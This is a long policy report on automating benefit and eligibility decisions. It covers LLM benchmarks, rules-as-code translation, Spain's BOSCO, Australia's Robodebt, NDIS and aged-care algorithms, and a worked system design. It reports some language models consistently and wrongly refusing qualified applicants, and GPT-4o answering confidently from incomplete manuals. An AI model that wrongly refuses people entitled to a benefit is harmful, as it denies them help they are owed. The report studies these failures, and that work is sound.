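(500 hours **and** a licence) **or** (aged 60 or over **and** the mission is not orbital) **or** (1,000 hours)

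A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes under the third alternative. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused this person on every run. They seem to have treated the exemption for experienced pilots as also depending on age.

The table gives the share of correct answers on three of the tests. A dash means that the model did not take that test.

| Model | English (43 scenarios) | Spacecraft, March (68) | Spacecraft, April (68) | Insurance, March (58) | Insurance, April (74) |
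|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | – | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 99% | – | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 88% | – | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 75% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 49% | 46% (of 48) | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | – | 79% | 88% |

The eighth model, GPT-5.3, took only 11 of the insurance scenarios and got seven right. Every model that took the test on life in the UK, which has no nested exceptions, scored 100%.

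All the errors in the March tests were wrongful refusals. Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios, and when the researchers ran each of them ten more times, it gave the wrong answer all 70 times. A model can therefore be as consistently wrong as a mistyped rule, and taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped. When the researchers then told the model to evaluate each exemption separately, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but it also approved 20 people who didn't qualify, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

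The engine scored 100% throughout, but this was almost guaranteed because the answer key came from the same encoded rules that the engine ran. All three authors work for Aethis, the company that makes the engine. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios, but a non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios and their answers.

The scores are also a poor guide to current models. By April, most of the failures from March had disappeared. On 20 harder insurance scenarios that the researchers then added, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score at one setting and made one mistake at another. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may make few or none of the errors in the table.

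The better argument for the engine is that the models' answers changed between March and April, although their names did not. Most of the changes were improvements, but Sonnet 4.6 got two more spacecraft scenarios wrong. An agency that tested and approved a model in March could have been running something different six weeks later. An encoded rule stays the same until somebody edits it. An agency could get some of this stability by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, an option the benchmark did not cover.

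Simpson and colleagues also tested a combined system on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks that other researchers wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each text and filled in the fields, and the engine applied the rule. The combined system got 900 cases right, compared with 871 for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 879 for Opus 4.7 alone.

Of the 49 errors, only three came from the 99 cases whose rules had several conditions to combine. The other 46 came from 850 cases that mostly involved a single question about a text, such as whether a contract clause was of a certain type. In those cases the engine did little more than return the model's yes or no. Whether the invented household's $300 payment is a reimbursement is the same sort of question, so an agency shouldn't expect a rules engine to make the answer more accurate.

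### When a model writes the rule

A model can instead translate the law into code before any household applies. People check the code, and a rules engine runs it. Programmers have written law as code by hand since at least 1986, when the computer scientist Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The modern "rules as code" movement wants governments to publish an official version of their rules that computers can run.

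According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand started a programme of this kind in 2018, Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since that year, and France's finance administration has encoded parts of its tax law. Most projects are still pilots and focus on prescriptive rules such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation. In the United States, no government agency had published its eligibility code as open source by early 2025.

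Translation by hand is slow, and SNAP rules change often, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In a thesis completed in December 2025, part of his work with Sivan-Sevilla, Sunny asked four models to turn three eligibility rules for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, into statements for Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. Each model tried each rule 30 times with each type of prompt. An attempt succeeded if Z3 could read the statement and the statement kept the intended meaning.

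| Model | Minimal instructions | General guidance | Exact template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 7% | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 27% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 23% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 20% | 73% |

The prompt mattered far more than the model. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably need less help to write statements that Z3 can read.

The statements may not be good law, because the thesis's own answer key looks wrong. One of its three reference rules makes an applicant eligible if they are 60 or over or have a disability. Another makes an applicant ineligible if they do not live in the county where they apply. Read literally, these rules make a 62-year-old who applies in the wrong county both eligible and ineligible. In the real programme, a household with an older or disabled member is exempt from the gross income limit but must normally still meet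 the net limit and the other conditions. A model that reproduced the first rule perfectly would have counted as a success, but an agency that used its output would have approved wealthy applicants aged 60 or over.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments in which Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested GPT-4o on a wider range of benefit rules in 2024 and early 2025. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to fill in the blank values in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Using only its training data, the model got none of the three states' income or asset limits right. It did much better on rules that are the same nationwide, such as work requirements.

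When the researchers let the model search state policy manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One exception was how long Georgia approves a household before it must renew. The relevant page was missing from the collection, and the model gave a wrong answer based on the pages it had, apparently treating them as complete.

In another experiment, GPT-4o had to write a complete program that determined who must register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. The researchers gave it the right policy text and tried three approaches:

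1. With a short prompt, the model found many of the relevant rules but wrote a program that could crash. To decide whether some 16- and 17-year-olds had to register, the program looked up their school status, which it had never asked for.
2. With detailed instructions, it wrote a better program that was still only partly correct. It also buried age limits and other thresholds in the code, where staff would have trouble updating them.
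3. Working in stages, from summary to outline to code, it did worse than with detailed instructions, because each stage inherited the mistakes of the one before. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who were medically unfit or cared for a young child. The outline then exempted every carer, when the policy exempts only those who look after a child under six or an incapacitated person. The final program didn't run.

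The researchers had expected the staged approach to work best. The most dangerous result would have been a program that ran without crashing but still contained the carer mistake, because the agency can see from a crash that something is wrong, but not from a plausible result for every applicant.

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for turning policies into machine-readable rules, reports that ambiguous language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules and that models can write plausible rules that are wrong. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, and got valid code 88.8% of the time. "Valid" means that the code follows Catala's grammar, so a program with the wrong income limit would still count as valid.

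Using a model to write rules has a large advantage over using it to decide cases. Lawyers and caseworkers can spend a month checking the resulting program before it affects anybody, but they can't give the same scrutiny to each of the thousands of interpretations a model makes once it is in service.

### BOSCO and the errors that encoded rules repeat

Human programmers make the same kind of mistake. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. People apply through their electricity supplier, which sends their details to a government program called BOSCO. The program checks the details against official records and reports whether the applicant meets the conditions. BOSCO applies fixed rules and uses no language model.

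Civio, a Spanish non-profit that investigates public administration, asked the government for BOSCO's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of technical documents but not the code. Civio concluded from the documents that BOSCO refused some people who were entitled to the discount, including some recipients of widows' pensions. Because the program was deterministic, it would refuse such a person each time they applied with the same facts.

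Civio then sued for the code. The government argued that releasing it would infringe intellectual property and endanger security, and two lower courts agreed. One of them also reasoned that BOSCO did not make the administrative decision and was only a step in the procedure, much as SCHUFA had argued about its credit scores. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court reversed those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the source code. It held that neither intellectual property nor security justified withholding the code of a program that helps determine who receives a social benefit.

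The ruling gives people a way to obtain the third property, a rule they can read, though in this case only years after the program started deciding applications. A published rule can still be wrong, but outsiders who know the law can check the rule against it and may notice groups of applicants the programmers forgot. Civio's experience also suggests that documents and test results can reveal a good deal without the code, and they are easier for a benefits adviser to read.

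Even specialists can mistake a program's output for the correct answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examined a test in which researchers grade language models on 300 tax calculations. The program that produced the official answers omitted an instruction that one line of the tax form cannot go below zero. Correcting this error changed 27 of the answers. A model that had followed the form properly in those 27 cases would have been marked wrong on them, which would have lowered its score by nine percentage points.

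Encoded law is usually checked by comparing one program with another. When researchers rewrote France's family benefit rules in Catala, the comparison exposed a mistake in existing software. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) places the mistake in OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits, while *Closing the Loop* places it in the benefit agency's own system. Either way, the comparison exposed the mistake because the two programs gave different results, and it would have missed any misreading of the law that both shared.

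*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* proposes checking encoded rules against records of real outcomes that do not come from another program. For benefits, appeal decisions are an obvious candidate because someone has looked closely at the facts and the law. But most people who are refused never appeal, so these decisions aren't a random sample. An agency would also need ordinary files, including approvals, that an experienced official has decided from the documents.

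Some errors are hard to find by testing because they start as small choices that nobody thought of as legal decisions. Researchers who studied the code behind French housing benefits call these "micro-choices". The income test above contains one. The program refuses a household when net income is *greater than* $2,250, so a household with exactly $2,250 passes. If the programmer had written "greater than or equal to", that household would fail. A default category for travel payments without a receipt would be another micro-choice.

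Errors are easier to repair when rules are encoded. Once an agency finds a mistake, it can correct every future case with one edit and run the new version on old files to identify everyone affected. With officials or language models, it would have to review each case again. But the agency has to be willing to look for mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a formula to raise unlawful debts for years while people complained about them.

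### Terms that resist encoding

Some legal terms have no complete list of conditions for a programmer to code. Under SNAP's work rules, a person who quits a job without "good cause" can lose benefits. The regulations give examples of good cause, such as illness, a household emergency or a lack of transport, but the list is not exhaustive, and the agency must consider the facts and circumstances of the case.

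Suppose a programmer turns the examples into a menu with five options, and none fits a worker who left her job because a colleague was threatening her. If the program treats the menu as complete, it returns "no good cause", although the law lets an official find that she had good cause. Adding "threats at work" as a sixth option helps her but not the next person with an unforeseen reason. A finite list can't reproduce a rule that the legislator deliberately left open. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge this limit in their own system, noting that welfare law contains open-textured standards and discretionary judgements that symbolic rules can't fully capture.

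The listed examples also need judgement. "Lack of transport" might cover a week-long bus strike or a broken-down car that the worker could have repaired, though two careful officials could disagree about the car.

Supporters of rules engines have a good reply, which is that the program doesn't have to answer the question. A rule can return three results instead of two: qualifies, does not qualify, or refer to an official. For good cause, it might look like this:

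```
if quit_job = "no"
    continue to the income test
if quit_job = "yes"
    send the file to an authorised official
    wait for a finding on good cause and written reasons
```

This is still a deterministic rule. Given the same entries, it always sends the same files to an official, and anyone can read the rule to see which ones. An agency could also let the program accept certain well-documented reasons automatically, such as a hospital stay, and send every other reason to a person. A choice from the menu could then lead to automatic acceptance but never to automatic rejection. A language model could summarise the worker's account for the official, but if it also chose between "good cause" and "no good cause", and nobody checked its choice, the agency would have the same problem it had with the $300.

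If the program refers contested terms to officials, it may save them little time, because those terms tend to come up in the cases that already take longest. Somebody must also decide in advance which terms are clear enough for the program to handle. Even "income" can be unclear, for example when a pay slip lists an amount for travel.

Once the official answers, the program receives only a word or a tick. In the citizenship benchmark, for example, the rule on knowledge of life in the UK has a field that records whether an official has used discretion to waive the requirement. The engine treats this field as true or false, like the field for whether the applicant passed the test, so it processes a considered waiver and an accidental click in the same way. An appeal tribunal that wants to know why the official found no good cause will need the written reasons, because the program's trace shows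 only that the official entered "no".

The referral also depends on the form's wording. If the form asks "Did you quit your job?", the worker who fled the threats might answer "no" because she thinks she was forced out. The program would then move on to her income, and no official would consider why she left. The employer's records may later show that she resigned, and the agency may then treat her answer as false. An interviewer who asked her what had happened would have heard about the threats at the start.

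## When the law lets a fixed rule decide without a person

Most households that apply for the invented benefit have an ordinary pay slip that an official doesn't need to interpret. A program could approve or refuse their applications in a second. But where a statute gives the decision to an official, the agency needs new legislation before the program can decide alone. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR also normally requires a law with safeguards.

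### Germany, Finland and France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. Another legal provision must permit it, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. In German law, discretion concerns the outcome, such as whether to impose a penalty and the size of it, while a margin of judgment concerns whether the legal conditions for a decision are met. For example, if a law requires a candidate to be suited to the civil service, courts largely accept the authority's assessment of whether the candidate is suitable.

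Most vague legal terms leave no such margin, because German courts decide for themselves what the term means and whether the facts meet it. "Travel reimbursement" would probably be one of these terms, so Section 35a wouldn't stop a program from refusing the invented household over its $300, even though classifying the payment takes judgement.

German welfare law deals with that problem more directly. Under section 31a of the Social Code's tenth book, an office can automate a decision only if nothing about the case calls for an official. The office must also consider relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. If a tax return could lead to a fully automatic assessment, German tax law requires the form to include a field where taxpayers can write anything they think an official should look at. An entry there sends the matter to an official. With a field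 like that, the household could explain what the $300 was for before the program refused it.

Finland legislated after its deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration had no adequate legal basis for its automated decisions. Since May 2023 Finnish authorities may automate a decision if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. An official could classify the travel payment, for example, and leave the rest to the computer. The computer must apply rules that people have drawn up in advance from the law, which excludes a model that works out its own rules from past cases. Someone who doesn't get what they asked for must normally be able to seek reconsideration for free, and the authority can't automate the reconsideration.

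In France, senators challenged a 2018 data protection law that let agencies base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. They objected that a self-learning algorithm could apply rules that no authority had adopted. The Constitutional Council upheld the law that June, reasoning that it only let agencies apply rules and criteria they had defined in advance. The Council added that an agency must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to each person in detail how it handled their case. An agency therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

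A language model that an agency runs as a fixed copy doesn't change while in use, so that ban might not apply to it. The duty to explain would be harder to meet, since a model's stated reasons may be unreliable. The French law also bars an agency from deciding an appeal by algorithm alone, and from relying solely on an algorithm if secrecy prevents the agency from disclosing the main features.

### Britain, Australia and the computer as official

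British law took a simpler approach much earlier. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions. It makes no exception for discretionary decisions or for any type of software.

A computer with this authority can still apply an unlawful rule. Universal credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, depends on what a claimant earns in each monthly assessment period. Four working mothers had paydays close to the end of their periods. When a weekend or bank holiday brought a payday forward, the system counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next, and the women lost money. The government argued, among other things, that an exception would be difficult to build into the automated system. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the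 government's failure to provide for claimants in this position was irrational.

Australian statutes usually treat the computer's result as an official's decision. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each result as the department head's own decision. This avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich*, since nobody has to show that a person reached a conclusion. A claimant can also appeal against the result as if the department head had made it. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that federal law had 46 provisions of this general kind by 2024, many without safeguards.

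| Law | Does it exclude discretion? | Does it exclude systems that make their own rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, and margins of judgment | Not expressly |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Yes, unless an official has considered that part | Yes |
| France, 2018 ruling | No | Yes, unless the agency controls and approves the changes |
| UK, section 2 | No | No |
| Australia, section 6A | No | No |

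The March 2026 guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel is more cautious than section 6A. It requires express authority for a system that makes decisions, and a provision that names, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. This will usually be a minister or the head of an agency, although the provision may instead name an agency that is a separate legal entity. If a decision involves judgement, such as whether somebody made "reasonable efforts", the department should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for a bill. The guidance also warns that Senate committees will check whether the system might fetter a discretion.

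### Robodebt

The guidance exists partly because of Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare. Benefit recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office had only a total for each job, often covering a whole year. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of figures and asked people to explain any difference, if necessary with pay slips that were several years old. If they didn't explain it, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

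Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The total is right, so a check of the annual figure would find no error. But the formula has moved A$13,000 of her wages into fortnights when she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules. The system calculates that each of her 13 payments was too high by A$425, half of the A$850 above that threshold, and issues a demand for A$5,525 that she does not owe.

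Averaging gives the right answer if a person earned the same amount every fortnight. But the formula was most often used on people who claimed unemployment benefits for part of a year. Many of them had just lost a job or were between casual jobs, so their earnings varied and the formula was least accurate for them.

The rule was deterministic, so it would produce the same A$5,525 every time, and anyone with a calculator could follow the steps. It was unlawful because an average doesn't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Section 6A could make the computer's result the department head's decision, but the department head had no power to raise a debt on that evidence either.

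Deanna Amato, one of the people who sued, had received a demand for about A$2,750. When the government obtained her pay records, it calculated that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 it conceded that her debt was not valid. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a news summary on the website of the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, gives a figure of at least 450,000 people.

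A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation, but the cabinet proposal stated that no change in the law was needed. The Commission recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

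A caseworker at the end of the process might have spotted some of the false debts, but only by asking for evidence that the scheme was designed not to require. The error was in the rule, and the people who could have corrected it were the lawyers and senior officials who approved it.

### The disability insurance law of 2026

Australia's broadest attempt to authorise automated decisions concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A bill introduced in 2026 lets the chief executive of the scheme's agency arrange for computer programs to take "administrative action", which includes exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Each of these is something that German law does not let computers do or that the judges in *Pintarich* thought only a person could do.

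The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out the government's case. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day and couldn't handle them by hand, so it wants clear legal authority for the software it already uses. The memorandum also argues that the wording is a smaller change than it appears. For example, the law forbids the agency to pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that the claim arrived in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a computer can check whether a claim was on time by comparing two dates.

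Before automating any step that involves judgement, the chief executive must issue a written procedure that lists circumstances objective enough for a computer to detect and specifies the outcome that must "always" follow from each. In the memorandum's illustration, some circumstances always lead to yes and others to no, and the program sends every other case to a person. The agency might automatically approve routine, low-cost equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's plan.

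The three-way rule, which would send "good cause" cases to an official, is a sensible design, but its list of automatic refusals is its weak point. A program that must always refuse in a listed circumstance fetters the discretion completely. Parliament can authorise this, but doing so replaces the discretion with a rule for those cases.

Brennan and colleagues, who work at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that they knew of no other Australian law that expressly automated discretion. They would generally prohibit it unless the result clearly benefited the person affected. They raised several more specific objections to the bill as introduced:

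- The minister can extend automation to any other provision of the scheme's main Act. If judgement is involved, the minister need only be satisfied that this is "appropriate".
- Parliament can veto the minister's extensions but not the chief executive's written procedures.
- Only the chief executive can replace a wrong result with a correct one under the new power, and nobody can make the chief executive consider a request.
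- Nothing in the text guarantees that ordinary staff will oversee the computer's results.

The chief executive could be a serious bottleneck, with 66 errors to correct each day if the software got one claim in 10,000 wrong. The memorandum's answer is that people can also complain or use their ordinary rights of review.

The first provisions on the list mostly concern claims and payments, so the bill didn't immediately automate decisions about who qualifies for the scheme. The government is considering automation for the age and residency conditions, which are fairly objective for most applicants. It is much harder to decide whether someone's disability substantially reduces what they can do, but the minister's power to extend automation is broad enough to cover that decision too.

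After the inquiry, the government added a duty to publish each written procedure seven days before the chief executive makes it. People will be able to read the rule before it applies to any case, whereas for years nobody outside government could do this with Spain's BOSCO. But a week gives a disability group very little time to find a mistake, and the chief executive does not have to answer comments. The revised text still lets the minister extend automation and still bans delegating the power to correct results.

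Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it into law the next day, according to the scheme's official website (NDIS, 2026). The Senate had approved it by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The automation powers were due to start a week after the signing.

According to the memorandum, the law treats a computer's action as the chief executive's own for all purposes and leaves existing review rights in place. This contradicts Weisenberger's further claim that the law removes the right of appeal. Brennan and colleagues raise a better-founded worry about a separate planned reform, under which a computed assessment of someone's needs would be only an "input" to their funding plan. A tribunal could then order a new assessment but could not change the plan itself.

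### Aged care funding that assessors can't change

In Australia's aged care system, the law keeps an official in the process but takes away the power to disagree with an algorithm's result. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each older person who wants help at home and recorded the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then sets the level of funding. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based.

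A human delegate formally makes the decision, but emails and guidance released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that the delegate has little discretion. The Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people by the methods that the rules prescribe, which include the algorithm. Staff can override the result to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care, but the department instructed them not to use the override to move somebody between levels of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

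Under section 6A, a computer makes the decision and the law attributes it to an official, whereas in aged care the official formally decides but must adopt the computer's output. Applicants may find the aged care arrangement more confusing, because they meet a trained assessor who seems to have a say over the funding level but has none.

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This argument deserves some weight, given how much human examiners differ in American disability insurance. But consistency is valuable here only if the algorithm measures need well. The department cites a 2023 trial of 22,000 assessments, but Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the trial data, noted that it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to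 run a new classification for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding.

By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review, according to Brennan and colleagues. Aged Care Guide, a website for people seeking care, reports that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. That share is too high to dismiss, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate, since people with a good reason to complain are more likely to request a review.

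According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two of the Robodebt Commission's recommendations. He called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He did not test how often the results were wrong.

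The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation. An opposition bill to restore the override had already passed the Senate, but Aged Care Insite reports that it then stalled. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for legislation. The government plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of the classification method.

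### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, has proposed a single set of rules for all federal agencies. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the statement that accompanied her bill on 7 September, she objects that the aged care change covers only "clearly incorrect" cases and does nothing for people in other programmes. Her bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let a person override high-risk ones, and provide a quick review.

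The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. At least 23 agencies automate decisions and only four disclose it on their websites, according to the news summary on Chaney's site. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page with a machine-written summary, says the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require a risk assessment before they automate anything the bill covers. The bill would give agencies no new power to automate, so they would still need authority from another statute.

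The bill would fill a gap, because each of the 46 or more existing provisions has its own safeguards or none. But it has little chance of passing, because the government is developing its own framework, on which it started consulting in 2024, and is unlikely to support the bill. OPAX records no progress since the day she introduced it.

### What a rule needs before it may decide alone

The law must authorize both the use of a computer and the content of the rule it applies. Robodebt's designers had a statute that let computers make decisions, but none that let anyone treat an income average as proof. For the invented benefit, the legislature would need to permit automatic refusals, and the $2,900 limit would have to come from the law, not from a programmer.

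**Legal correctness** needs checking again whenever the law changes, because a program that was correct when it was approved can become wrong without any change to its code. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 Ombudsman's report on jobseekers whose benefits an Australian system had cancelled. Parliament had given officials discretion over cancellation, but the software unlawfully continued to cancel payments automatically.

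**Reliable inputs** are facts about what the rule tests. The tax office's annual totals may have been accurate, but they were the wrong evidence for a fortnightly test. The household's $300 is a smaller example of the same problem. An agency can reduce this risk by showing applicants the figures and categories it will use and asking whether they are right. If an applicant says they are wrong, or if a language model chose the category, a person should review the case before the program refuses the applicant.

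A power to override can mean a power to correct errors or a power to make exceptions. Every agency needs staff who can correct a wrong entry or a misread law, and ordinary caseworkers should have that power because a chief executive can't use it often enough. The invented benefit's income limit allows no exceptions. Exceptions make more sense in aged care, because a score built from past assessments can't include everything that affects how much help a person needs. If assessors make exceptions too freely, the department can require written reasons and audit them. If many assessors override the same result, the rule probably needs changing.

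**A route to review** must lead to a person who can examine the inputs and the rule, as French and Finnish law require in different ways. The agency must also act on what reviewers find. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against these unpublished rulings, and it kept using averaging on everyone else for more than two years.

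## A worked eligibility system, from application to notice

The design in this section needs statutory authority. Suppose the law on the invented benefit lets a computer program grant an application when the household meets every condition, and treats each grant as the decision of the agency's head. Only caseworkers with delegated power may refuse an application, and awarding less than the household asked for counts as a refusal. A SNAP office could not use this design under the current rules, which let only merit staff certify households.

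### From the pay slip to the income test

The household applies on 2 March with a name, an address and a signature, and uploads the pay slip. The program records the date and opens a file even if the rest of the form is blank.

A language model then reads the pay slip and lists each item with its exact words and page: "basic pay, $2,700, page 1" and "travel, $300, page 1". The model has no authority to make findings of fact. Its instructions do not ask for "monthly income", because a single figure would in effect decide whether the travel payment counts as income. The system stores the pay slip, the model's version, its instructions and its output, so staff can tell whether a wrong figure came from the document or the model.

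A page reference makes a figure easy to check, but it doesn't show what the model missed. If the model skipped a line on page 2 requiring workers to return unspent travel money, the list would still look complete. Caseworkers therefore need the whole document beside the list. The US health department, HHS (2024), took a similar view in a plan for state benefit agencies, written under an executive order that has since been revoked. It rated chatbots that point staff to a policy manual as low risk if staff must check the cited passage before going on.

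The household also sees the list. It accepts the $2,700 figure, which matches the state's wage records, so no official needs to confirm it. The program then runs the income test with the $300 in each category. The results differ, so it sends the question to a caseworker without showing her which answer leads to which result.

She has delegated power to find this fact. She reads the pay slip, writes to the employer and calls the household. She then enters a dollar amount rather than a category, and records in her own words what she relied on and why. The model's output would in effect replace her finding if the screen opened with "income" already selected, or if her manager expected her to finish a file every minute. HHS listed a pace that prevents meaningful review as a cause of automation bias.

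The rules engine applies both limits and stores the inputs, the version of the rules and the result for each condition. It can't refuse anybody, but a failed condition can become a refusal if another program acts on it.

Something close to this happened in Idaho, where Medicaid pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how an assessor entered scores and software turned them into an annual budget, then exported that figure directly into a letter to the person. The state argued that the budget was only a calculation and that people lost nothing until staff refused particular services. The Ninth Circuit had rejected that argument at an earlier, preliminary stage of the case. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), it reasoned that people normally could not buy services above the budget,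 so a lower figure had already taken services away.

### Grant or refusal

Suppose the employer confirms that it repays bus fares against receipts, and the receipts total $300. The caseworker enters the whole amount as reimbursement, the household passes both limits, and the program grants the application that night. Because the statute expressly gives the program's grant legal effect, the household avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where a computer-generated letter in the taxpayer's favour did not bind the tax office. The grant letter lists the figures and includes a request that the household report mistakes, since a wrong grant can later leave it with a debt.

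Now suppose the employer pays every worker a flat $300 and this worker walks to work. The full $300 counts as income, which puts the household over both limits. The file goes to a second caseworker, Ana Ruiz, who has the power to refuse. She receives the pay slip, the employer's letter, the notes of the telephone call and the rule's text. She does not see her colleague's finding or the engine's result until she has recorded her own answer and reasons. If the two caseworkers disagree, a supervisor reads the documents. If they agree, Ruiz tells the household what she expects to count and gives it a week to respond before she decides.

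Notes like hers would also satisfy the OPM hiring memo, which calls for an independent conclusion tied to specific documents. A ready-made paragraph of reasons would undo much of this work, because she could sign it without opening the pay slip.

### What the system may call each result

| Phrase | Who sees it | What it asserts | What may follow | What may not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Document states" | Caseworker and household | These words or figures are on the cited page | Either of them corrects it | Classification of the payment |
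| "Needs review" | Caseworker | A fact is missing, unclear or disputed, and could change the result | The caseworker reads the documents and asks the household | A fraud flag, or extra time for the agency |
| "Criterion met on confirmed facts" | Caseworker and household | One condition holds on the listed facts | The next condition, or a grant once all of them hold | "You are eligible" while other conditions are open |
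| "Criterion not shown" | Caseworker | The confirmed facts do not establish one condition | A request for evidence, or a caseworker's decision | A refusal letter, a closed file or a cut to a current benefit |
| "Granted under section 9" | Household and staff | Every condition holds and the benefit is awarded | Payment | Cancellation without notice and an official's decision |
| "Refused by Ana Ruiz" | Household and staff | An authorised official has decided | The notice and a right to review | Any use before she signs |

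"Criterion not shown" can mean either that evidence is missing or that the evidence suggests the criterion isn't met, so the caseworker's screen must show which applies. If evidence is missing, the household should get a plain request for the missing item instead of the phrase, which is easy to mistake for a refusal.

The word "denied" belongs only in the last row. Before Ruiz signs, nothing has been denied, but people and programs will still act on the word. A telephone agent who sees "denied" will tell the caller that the application has failed, and the caller may then not send the employer's letter. Another program may read the same field and close the file. "Likely denial" is hardly better, since it gives Ruiz an answer before she has read anything. It is safest to build the database so that only her signature can set the status to "denied".

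### What courts have required of notices

Idaho's 2011 letters gave each person a budget figure and mentioned a needs assessment and a file review, but did not explain why the figure had fallen. The state had changed its formula, which no longer counted help with mobility and started from $24,476.75 instead of $54,965.65, although it now adjusted for a person's living situation. The Ninth Circuit held that a notice must give reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense".

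The state then proposed three new notices, and the trial judge, Lynn Winmill, rejected all of them. In 2014 he objected that one notice listed factors that "may have affected" a budget without identifying the ones that did, according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). The last notice let an assessor tick a box to say she had "observed or verified" a change. Winmill pointed out that a man whose budget fell because his speech had supposedly improved could not contest that finding without knowing whether the assessor had heard him speak or relied on someone else.

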